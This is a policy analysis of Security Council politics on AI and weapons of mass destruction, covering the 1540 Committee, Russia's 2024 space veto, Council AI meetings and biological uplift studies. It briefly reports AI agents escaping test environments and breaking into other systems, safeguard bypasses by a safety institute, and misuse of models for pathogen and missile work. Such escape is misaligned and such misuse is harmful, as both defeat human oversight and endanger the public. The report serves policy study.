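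Much of the text repeated earlier resolutions, and most of the disagreement was over the new proposals. These were modest, since nobody was asking states to control a new class of technology, but the members still could not agree on a list of tasks for the committee's nine experts. Russia also seems to have been willing to put the committee at risk over a paragraph on women's participation, although it may have been bluffing because it expected Mexico to give way.

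The two readings are compatible. All five permanent members wanted the committee to continue because they shared an interest in its work, and they could agree on terms because renewal required little of them. The second reason matters more for AI, because a binding resolution would have to create new duties, and no permanent member accepted one in the 2022 negotiations. The closest parallel is the dispute over how the review should refer to emerging technologies, which ended in general wording. Russia objected mainly to the committee's powers and to language on gender, and it did not question the ban on helping non-state actors obtain WMD. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that Russia would resist new monitoring than that it would oppose any new rule.

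The committee's later record also suggests that Council members could vote unanimously to renew it without agreeing on what it should do. Switzerland, which sat on the Council in 2023 and 2024, welcomed an agreed work programme but complained that members had blocked substantive work prepared by the chair. In 2025 the committee revised its annual programme six times without adopting it. At a Council briefing that November, the United States protested that one member's opposition had kept the committee's experts from attending regional meetings, while Russia accused others of trying to expand the experts' role.

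### Preparations for the 2027 review

Resolution 2663 requires the committee to hold and report on two comprehensive reviews, one before December 2027 and another before its mandate ends on 30 November 2032. Governments that want the 1540 system to deal with AI could try to use the first review. Britain told the Council in March 2026 that the review was a chance to develop "clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution" (UK Government, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, 2026).

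In December 2025 the committee adopted a paper on how to run the review, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes. It has since started to update its matrices, the tables that record each state's laws and controls, and has invited governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. The committee also agreed its 2026 work programme from a single draft. In an interview in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (2026), Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who works on the committee, said this was partly because the text deliberately avoided areas of likely disagreement.

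The committee has been preparing without a permanent chair because Council members could not agree on who should lead their committees in 2026. Each month's Council president has filled in. By July this had become the longest gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026). The deadlock continued in late August, and The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) traces it to a dispute unrelated to Resolution 1540. In March the committee also had only six of its nine experts, and it needs more time for translation because of UN staff cuts. A late review is quite possible, as in 2020, but a missed deadline would matter less this time because the mandate runs for another five years.

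None of the committee's agreed texts appears to mention AI so far. The UN's summary of Resolution 2663 and Security Council Report's accounts of the negotiations refer only to science, technology and emerging technologies in general. Navalta does not list AI among the priorities of the 2026 programme either. UNODA's newsletter does describe discussions of AI at an export-control forum in Manila in March, at the launch of an online course in May and at a University of Warwick symposium in June. UNODA staff have also sought funding for an AI tool that would help national officials identify controlled goods and detect proliferation risks.

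## Why Russia vetoed the 2024 resolution on nuclear weapons in outer space

About seventeen months after the Council renewed the 1540 Committee, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that mostly restated a ban Moscow had accepted in 1967. The draft concerned WMD, named no country and imposed no new binding duty, so its text required less of the five permanent members than Resolution 1540 had.

### An accusation about a satellite

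On 15 February 2024 the White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite capability, but said that Russia had not deployed it and that it could not cause physical destruction on Earth. He refused to say whether it was nuclear (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024). *U.S. Warns of New Russian ASAT Program* (Kimball, 2024) reports that American officials also said the system would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Article IV of that treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other WMD in orbit or elsewhere in space. It does not forbid other anti-satellite weapons, so the officials were strongly implying that this one was nuclear.

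A nuclear explosion in orbit would immediately damage satellites within its line of sight. The Earth's magnetic field would trap charged particles from the blast, which would damage many more satellites over the following weeks. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific eventually disabled at least six satellites, a large share of those then working. Samson, Walton and Brett (2025) point out in *FAQ*, a Secure World Foundation briefing, that such a weapon cannot target only one country's satellites and would harm Russia's too.

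President Vladimir Putin called the accusations "unfounded" on 29 February and said that Washington wanted to drag Russia into negotiations on American terms.

### Six weeks of negotiation

The United States and Japan circulated a draft resolution on 14 March. The final text, published by the UN Security Council (2024), affirmed that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must comply with it, including Article IV's ban on placing WMD in space. It also went further than the treaty, which does not ban developing such weapons. Paragraph 6 called on all UN members not to develop WMD "specifically designed to be placed in orbit around the Earth". The draft did not cite Chapter VII, and its main verbs were "urges", "calls upon" and "affirms". The Council would have decided only to keep the matter under review.

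Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) describes two rounds of talks, many bilateral discussions and three revised drafts. The sponsors put a fourth version under a silence procedure on 9 April. China and Russia, which wanted the text to oppose weapons of every kind in space, objected two days later. The sponsors offered a paragraph on the need for further measures against an arms race, including "political commitments and legally binding instruments". Russia found this inadequate and, joined by China, proposed an amendment.

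The amendment called on all states to prevent "for all time" the placement of weapons in space and the threat or use of force there, and to negotiate binding agreements to that end. Its language came from a General Assembly resolution. When the Council's fifteen members voted on that resolution in October 2023, seven were in favour, seven were against and one abstained. Russia therefore had good reason to expect the amendment to fail.

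### The votes of April and May

The official record, the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), shows that on 24 April the members split over the amendment the same way they had in the Assembly. Algeria, China, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique, Russia and Sierra Leone voted in favour. France, Japan, Malta, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Switzerland abstained. The Council then voted on the unamended draft, which 65 countries had co-sponsored. Thirteen members supported it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

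Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, said there was no need to repeat the ban on WMD in space, which had been in force for 57 years. He said Western governments were hiding their unwillingness to give up other weapons in space by singling out WMD, and he accused Washington of introducing the draft only to vilify Russia. He also objected that the draft would create "new restrictions" found nowhere in existing law, and that the Council was the wrong place to create them.

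The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that a government following the rules should have no difficulty reaffirming them, and asked what Russia could be hiding. Japan's ambassador, Kazuyuki Yamazaki, said the sponsors had kept the resolution narrow because they wanted a unanimous vote. He argued that the treaty China and Russia wanted could not be verified and would not cover threats such as the ground-launched missile Russia used to destroy a satellite in 2021. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, said the amendment gave one side of a debate that governments were having elsewhere.

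Nebenzia's complaint about new restrictions became much less convincing within a month. Russia circulated its own draft on 30 April, and the final version (UN Security Council, 2024) repeated the sponsors' paragraph against developing WMD for use in space, their main addition to existing law. It also included the failed amendment and a call to conclude a treaty as soon as possible. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024), Russia held one round of negotiations and, after Japan objected to a revised text on 13 May, put a further version forward for a vote the same day.

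The vote on 20 May was seven in favour, seven against and one abstention, with every member voting as it had on the amendment. Samson and colleagues describe the French, British and American votes as vetoes, but the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024) attributes the failure to a lack of votes, since the draft was two votes short of the nine it needed. Ecuador voted for the draft but asked why Russia had set up "a useless process whose outcome was already known". Switzerland thought the two drafts had enough in common for an agreement, but saw no flexibility or trust.

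### Why China abstained

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said in April that his government agreed with the draft on the Outer Space Treaty but found it "incomplete and unbalanced" without the amendment. He also said that specialised disarmament bodies should handle the subject, and that rushing to a vote while members were divided would weaken the Council's authority. Fu rejected Thomas-Greenfield's accusation that China was protecting Russia.

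Russia's vote was enough to defeat the draft, so China's abstention had no effect on the result, and it is hard to tell what China would have done if Russia had abstained. Better evidence comes from December 2024, when the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted on a similar text. It passed by 167 votes to 4, with Russia against and China among six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. China probably abstained in April because it supported a ban but disliked the draft's narrow scope.

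### Why a familiar duty met a veto

Governments disagreed about what to ban in space long before the American accusation. In 1981 Western governments asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to consider a ban on anti-satellite systems, while the Soviet bloc asked it to negotiate a treaty against stationing any weapon in space. China and Russia proposed their own treaty in 2008 and updated it in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could define a space weapon fairly or check compliance, because many satellites have both civilian and military uses. The issue remains open, and PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reports that experts still want to update the 1967 treaty.

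This dispute explains why the amendment failed but only partly explains the veto, because other governments that shared Russia's stated position did not vote against the draft. Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone wanted the broader ban but supported the narrower draft after the amendment failed. China, which had sponsored the amendment, abstained.

The sponsors' decision to hold a vote without a deal also explains the veto only in part. They knew two permanent members had objected, and may have calculated that a lone Russian veto would embarrass Moscow. But they could not offer a concession as easy as deleting "interdict" had been in 2004, because Russia wanted to add a clause that three other permanent members opposed. The disagreement dated from 1981, and more time would probably not have settled it.

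The clearest difference between Russia and the other supporters of a broad ban was that the United States had accused Russia of building the weapon in question. The draft named no country, but it appeared a month after the accusation, and paragraph 6 described what Russia was alleged to be doing. A vote in favour would have given other governments a text to quote against Russia if the programme became public. It might also have looked like a concession to American pressure, so Russia had a motive for the veto even if the accusation was false.

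Russia's rival draft contained the same paragraph, but this seems to be weak evidence against this explanation, because Russia could offer those words at little risk when it expected the draft to fail. Its conduct in the General Assembly is stronger evidence. *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia had "no objection to reaffirming" the treaty's obligations, but feared that a text limited to WMD might seem to legitimise other weapons. The resolution mentioned a ban on all weapons in space as one possible further measure, but Russia still voted against it after two of the Russian amendments had failed.

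The programme's existence is still disputed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Russia values anti-satellite weapons as a way to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, which would give it a reason to build one. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026). German media reported the same month that Russia had already assembled such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, and could launch it as early as December. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda (Cotterell, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, 2026). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole that he saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole,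 *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026).

The accusation is therefore the most likely reason Russia vetoed the draft instead of abstaining, and the older dispute gave Russia a respectable argument for the veto. The evidence does not rule out the simpler motive that Russia did not want to give the United States a diplomatic success during the war in Ukraine.

### The end of the North Korea panel

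Four weeks before the space vote, Russia vetoed another American draft on WMD. It would have extended the mandate of the Panel of Experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, imposed over the country's nuclear and missile programmes. The UN General Assembly's *The 68th and 69th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2024) notes that the draft received thirteen votes in favour on 28 March. Russia voted against and China abstained, as they would in April.

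Russia's representative said he saw no "added value" in the panel's work, according to the United Nations. South Korea's representative replied that the panel helped governments apply a complex set of sanctions and that not renewing it would abolish it. The panel closed when its mandate expired at the end of April. In the May debate on space, Britain accused Russia of breaching the Council's resolutions on North Korea. If Britain was right, Russia was ending scrutiny of its own conduct, which would fit the most likely explanation of the space veto.

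The sanctions remained in force because they had no end date. To lift them, the Council would have needed a new resolution, which any other permanent member could have vetoed. The panel did have an end date, so Russia could end it by blocking its renewal. The 1540 Committee's mandate also expires, but Russia has less reason to close that body, because it can already block the committee's decisions from within. If a resolution on AI created an independent panel with a fixed term, any permanent member could shut it down at each renewal.

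### What carries over to AI

The 2024 draft concerned weapons that only a few states could build, and Russia had been accused of building one. The veto is therefore weak evidence that Russia would oppose a binding resolution aimed only at non-state actors. The 2022 renewal is a closer comparison for that kind of resolution.

The case is more useful as a warning about how a sponsor introduces a draft. Neutral wording did not help because every government knew the United States had Russia in mind. An AI draft that mentioned only non-state actors could face the same problem if it followed an accusation that a Chinese or American company's model had helped someone make a weapon.

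A draft on AI could also become tied to a broader dispute, for example over military uses of AI. The United States objected to a ban on space weapons on the grounds that ordinary satellites can serve as weapons. A similar objection applies to AI, since models can help both legitimate chemists and would-be poisoners. Any government that disliked a draft could say that nobody had defined a dangerous model or shown how to verify the rules. Softer language might not win that government over, since Russia vetoed a draft resolution on space that contained no binding order.

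## What the Council has discussed and agreed on AI so far

The drafts of 2004, 2022 and 2024 all concerned weapons that governments had argued about for decades. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI only on 18 July 2023, when Britain convened one. Members have discussed the subject every year since but have put little about it in writing. Judging by press and UN accounts, they have not addressed AI-enabled WMD risk or told states to control AI models in any text they have adopted.

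### The first three meetings

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the 2023 meeting. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China did not want the technology to become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Guterres briefed the Council and, as he later recalled, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body to help govern AI. The General Assembly created the institutions that followed. In August 2025 it set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can inform governments but cannot bind them.

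Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired the second meeting, on 19 December 2024. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the expert witnesses did not describe an emergency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed significantly greater threats than search engines and textbooks. If he was right, the Council had little reason at that point to issue a new order on AI and weapons, but he expected later systems to surpass human intellectual abilities. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted global safety standards and a multilateral research institute. Blinken pointed to voluntary commitments by American companies and a G7 code of conduct for developers.

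Neither meeting seems to have led to a Council text. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Council's documents on the subject up to August 2025: the records of these two meetings and a presidential statement on science and technology, which the Council adopted in October 2024 on Switzerland's initiative.

Members also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, informal sessions that any of them can host. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025. One member noted there that the Council had sometimes asked its committees to review threats from new technologies periodically and explore measures against them, and suggested this as a model for the whole Council. This modest step would give members a regular occasion to consider AI and weapons without first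 agreeing on new duties.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third formal meeting on 24 September 2025, an open debate in which countries outside the Council could also speak. In its concept note, South Korea asked which risks from the misuse of AI were most immediate and how the Council could address them through its "tools and mandates", according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The aim stated in the UN's notice of the meeting was still only to foster a shared understanding.

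Two of the briefers raised weapons of mass destruction. The UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the debate, records Guterres saying that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist, warned that AI could lower these barriers for chemical and biological weapons in particular. He added that countries might not trust one another, so any agreement on AI would need technology for checking compliance. The negotiators of Resolution 1540 largely avoided this problem in 2004 by leaving each state to enforce its own laws.

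Some leaders wanted the Council to do more. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged it to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons, and a Yemeni leader warned of uncontrollable escalation if terrorists obtained the technology. The US representative rejected centralised international control of AI. The UN's press account of the debate mentions no adopted text.

Security Council Report found that most members broadly agreed that the misuse of AI could threaten international peace and security. They disagreed about whether the Council should be the body to respond. Some preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia in particular worried about pre-empting the results of talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Those talks were not about terrorists using AI to obtain WMD, so Russia's objection would apply less to a narrow draft on that subject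 than to a general text on AI.

### France's briefing on frontier models

On 23 September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The briefers were Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of three American AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models.

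France had to justify bringing AI to the Council, and argued that the technology spreads dual-use expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry. The Center on International Cooperation points out that this argument would bring AI within the Council's purview. The Council reasoned similarly in 2004, when it acted because dangerous materials and skills were spreading beyond governments. But the argument only gives the Council grounds to act, without settling whether states should restrict models, watch their users or guard laboratory supplies more closely. Barrot also compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that countries must now regulate AI as they had the atom.

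Amodei's request comes closest to an order on AI and WMD. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, common testing standards, and a system for notifying others of serious AI incidents.

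A ban on using AI for this purpose would add little to Resolution 1540, which applies to non-state actors whatever tools they use, or to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to make such weapons. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Amodei asked leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. That wording could cover the companies that develop models as well as the people who misuse them. A government might readily accept the ban on use but refuse the testing and verification that would make it effective.

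ABC News reports that Amodei and Altman wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council, but neither ABC News nor Xinhua says they asked for a binding resolution. Their appeal is still unusual because they were asking governments to write rules that their own companies would have to follow. The sponsors in 2004 had no comparable industry support to cite.

The other briefers proposed different measures. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. In Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Bengio describes a threat that no Council member can contain alone. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments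 and technical experts to share warnings. Delangue suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do. He was also the most sceptical of the four about how people describe the danger, and warned against fear-based narratives. He also warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies or countries.

All four briefers wanted better reporting or disclosure of incidents, but press reports attribute the request on biological weapons only to Amodei. If their testimony influences a draft resolution, the draft may be more likely to include a reporting system than a rule on weapons.

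The five permanent members disagreed in their replies. Britain and France supported common rules, the United States opposed new structures of global governance, and China defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by China's state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026). Accounts of the meeting mention no agreed text.

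### A broader debate in November

The Council's other discussions in the autumn of 2026 focused less on dangerous models. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The open debate on 24 November covered conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres devoted most of his remarks to AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods and the race between companies and countries.

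He did raise concerns that could motivate a binding resolution on WMD. He said that non-state armed groups as well as states could use AI for military purposes, and that such capabilities could increase risks in the life sciences. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating their risks. He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. This applies above all to the United States and China. Xinhua's report of the debate mentions no outcome.

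### What members have put in writing

Four texts are relevant, although one of them speaks only for the governments that issued it:

| Text | Who agreed to it | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement on science and technology, 21 October 2024 | All fifteen members | The Council will consider scientific advances more systematically |
| Joint statement on AI, 31 December 2025 | Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece | The four will keep AI's implications for the Council's mandate under review |
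| Counter-terrorism statement, 11 September 2026 | All fifteen members | The Council must counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI |
| Resolution 2840 on medical care in armed conflict, 7 December 2026 | Thirteen in favour; Russia and the United States abstained | Parties to conflicts should ensure that AI does not undermine the protection of medical care |

The 2024 statement is too general to reveal much about the permanent five's views on AI. The 2025 statement is specific to AI, but France is the only permanent member that joined it. Slovenia started it as its Council term ended. According to the Stimson Center, the statement takes no position on how to govern AI because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it. The statement describes AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats, among others, and says that uses of AI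 must comply with international law. Eleven Council members did not join, though they may not all have been asked.

The counter-terrorism statement is more useful evidence because it concerns non-state actors and all five permanent members accepted it. France had called a meeting to mark 25 years since the attacks of September 2001. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes the Council as saying it must "establish an effective system to counter terrorist use of new technologies", followed by the examples of drones, satellites, social media and AI. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that condemning terrorism was one of the few things the members did unanimously.

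Reports disagree about the form of this text. Global Issues, carrying a story from the UN's news service, reported that members were set to adopt a presidential statement. Prokerala, carrying an Indian news agency's story the next day, called it a press statement. The quoted words suggest a presidential statement because they use "the Security Council", while press statements normally use "the members of the Security Council". However, a journalist could have shortened the phrase. Either way, all fifteen members had to consent, and the text would not ordinarily bind states.

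Its content is also limited. The quoted passage sets an aim but does not establish the system it mentions, and it does not refer to WMD. Before the meeting, Global Issues expected the briefers to focus on how militants use AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. Even so, members had argued over the references to technology and which groups to name.

Resolution 2840 has greater formal weight, but it concerns the conduct of warring parties. Denmark proposed it as the first Council text devoted to medical care in war since 2016, according to *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a usvojilo rezoluciju o zaštiti medicinske njege u oružanom sukobu* (Federalna, 2026). *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones* (Massoud, 2026) describes it as the first Council resolution on the humanitarian effect of emerging warfare technology.

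The AI passage in the Council's resolution on protecting medical care probably does not bind anyone. Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026) reports that the Council "demands" that parties to conflicts respect medical facilities and let medical staff through, but only "calls on" them to ensure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine medical care. The Council also "affirms" that autonomous weapons need human control and judgment to comply with the laws of war, which states a view rather than giving an order. Xinhua's summary does not mention Chapter VII. One demand could apply to AI indirectly, since it tells parties not to interfere unlawfully with medical facilities by digital means, and an AI-assisted cyberattack would be one way to do so.

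China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said after the vote that the requirements to protect medical workers and let them pass were binding on every party to a conflict, as 长安街知事's *中国投赞成票，美、俄投了弃权票* (2026) reports. He did not include the passage on AI among those requirements, so his remarks leave open whether it is binding.

Xinhua and Federalna give no reasons for the Russian and American abstentions, and either government might have disliked other provisions in the resolution, including a warning that the Council could consider sanctions over attacks on medical care. The abstentions therefore shouldn't be counted as votes against the language on AI. The vote does show that no permanent member objected to a non-binding sentence about AI strongly enough to veto the whole text.

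A sponsor of a binding resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction could start from the language on terrorism that all five permanent members accepted in September 2026 and extend it to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the Council has not agreed any language on the duties that would be new, such as testing frontier models, licensing them or reporting incidents. Those ideas have come mainly from scientists, company heads and the Secretary-General, who have no vote on the Council.

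## Whether the five governments see a common threat

In early 2004, governments could point to the Khan network as proof that nuclear technology was already spreading. No terrorist group is publicly known to have built a weapon of mass destruction with AI's help, so governments have to judge the danger using experiments on novices, tests of models, and developers' accounts of how people misuse their products. Some of this evidence is worrying, but a government could dispute it if it wanted to.

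### How much AI helps novices

Researchers call the danger "uplift", meaning the ability an AI model gives people beyond what they could do with the internet alone. The largest laboratory trial found little of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

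This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further before failing. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. However, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a terrorist, did not have to obtain their own materials.

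Bad advice from the models explains some of the failures, although many commentators took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the commentators' reading against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. On one of the core tasks, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Only 12 succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

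Studies have already found that AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with AI scored higher than the experts. The study was small, with 10 people from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds, and solving problems on a computer is only part of making a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

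Experts disagree about how reassuring that gap is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. Their argument is about how hard the work is and does not depend on AI, but if they are right, even modest help from a model could matter.

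Research on the other weapons is thinner. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that non-experts drafted with and without a model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material effect only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Resolution 1540 does not name these weapons, so a new resolution that copied its categories could omit the only type for which the study confirmed an effect. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference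 in the quality of biological attack plans.

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a sensitive virology procedure, compared with people using the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to consult. It gave no figures for a comparison group in those laboratory studies, so those results do not contradict the American trial.

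The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research across the field, describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk. It attributes this to the material obstacles to making weapons and the difficulty of studying how much AI helps people make them. Given this uncertainty, one government can reasonably argue that states should act before the evidence is conclusive, while another can reasonably argue that the Council should not impose duties based on inconclusive evidence.

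### What developers have seen

In 2025 several large developers released models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic has since become more definite. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports the company's view that its older models could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological research when it tested them in 2025, but that its current ones are more able to complete complex scientific work.

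Other developers measure only how a new model compares with an existing one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Novices using Beam produced lower-scoring plans, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such a comparison helps a company decide whether its release would add to the danger, but it does not measure how dangerous the models already in circulation are, which a government considering a binding rule would need to know.

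AI safeguards have improved unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. Its specialists needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. New combinations of tools may also create weaknesses that these tests did not cover. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns of AI agents that run specialised biological software throughout a series of experiments.

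The closest thing to evidence of real attempts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) summarises its five biological cases, all of which involved scientists. One group, tied to a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for work on altering a virus. When Anthropic's model refused, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

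A resolution's sponsor would find these cases awkward to cite. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from them whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He added that the pathogens are real public health threats and that the American military studies such diseases too. If the scientists were working for governments, a resolution about non-state actors would not apply to them. If they were working for China or Russia, an American or British diplomat who cited the cases would be accusing a permanent member, which could lead to a veto like Russia's of the 2024 space resolution.

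Five of Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons raise the same problem, since three were in China and two in Russia. The sixth looks more like the threat Resolution 1540 addresses. A cell in northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls, used Anthropic's model to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and wanted a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. But Resolution 1540 covers missiles only if they are specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic reported no sign of that.

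### What the five governments have said

Four of the five governments have jointly stated a general concern. In November 2023, Britain, China, France and the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration expressed particular concern about misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Russia did not take part. In May 2024, ministers from Britain, France, the United States and more than twenty other countries issued a more specific statement in Seoul. They listed among severe risks the possibility that AI could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and stressed the importance of acting consistently with Resolution 1540. China did not sign that statement.

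China has nevertheless described much the same danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revised version warns that terrorists and extremists could use AI to acquire the knowledge and ability to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that this could make existing controls ineffective. The weapons and actors it describes closely match those in Resolution 1540. However, the framework is guidance for Chinese developers and regulators, and a government can recognise a danger at home without wanting the Council to deal with it.

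The US government accepts that the threat from AI-enabled weapons deserves testing, but has not made testing compulsory even for its own companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The center works with developers that agree to take part. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September 2026 that no US policy required companies to have their models assessed for such risks, according to Gounder.

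Britain has gone furthest in publishing evidence. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the institute's findings as adding "hard numbers" to a debate that had relied too much on speculation. France set up its national institute for evaluating AI more recently, in early 2025, but its clearest statements on weapons are diplomatic. It signed the Seoul text and used the same reasoning at the Council in September 2026, when it argued that AI spreads biological and chemical expertise.

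Russia is the outlier because it seems to have made no official statement connecting AI to WMD. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council in September 2025 that a race between rival powers to develop AI could create existential risks, as the arms race had. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reports that he also thought it too early for the Council to take up the subject. He was worried about competition between states and did not mention terrorists or WMD. Russia does take WMD terrorism seriously, since it proposed a treaty against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016. It has also accepted Council language on terrorists' use of AI.

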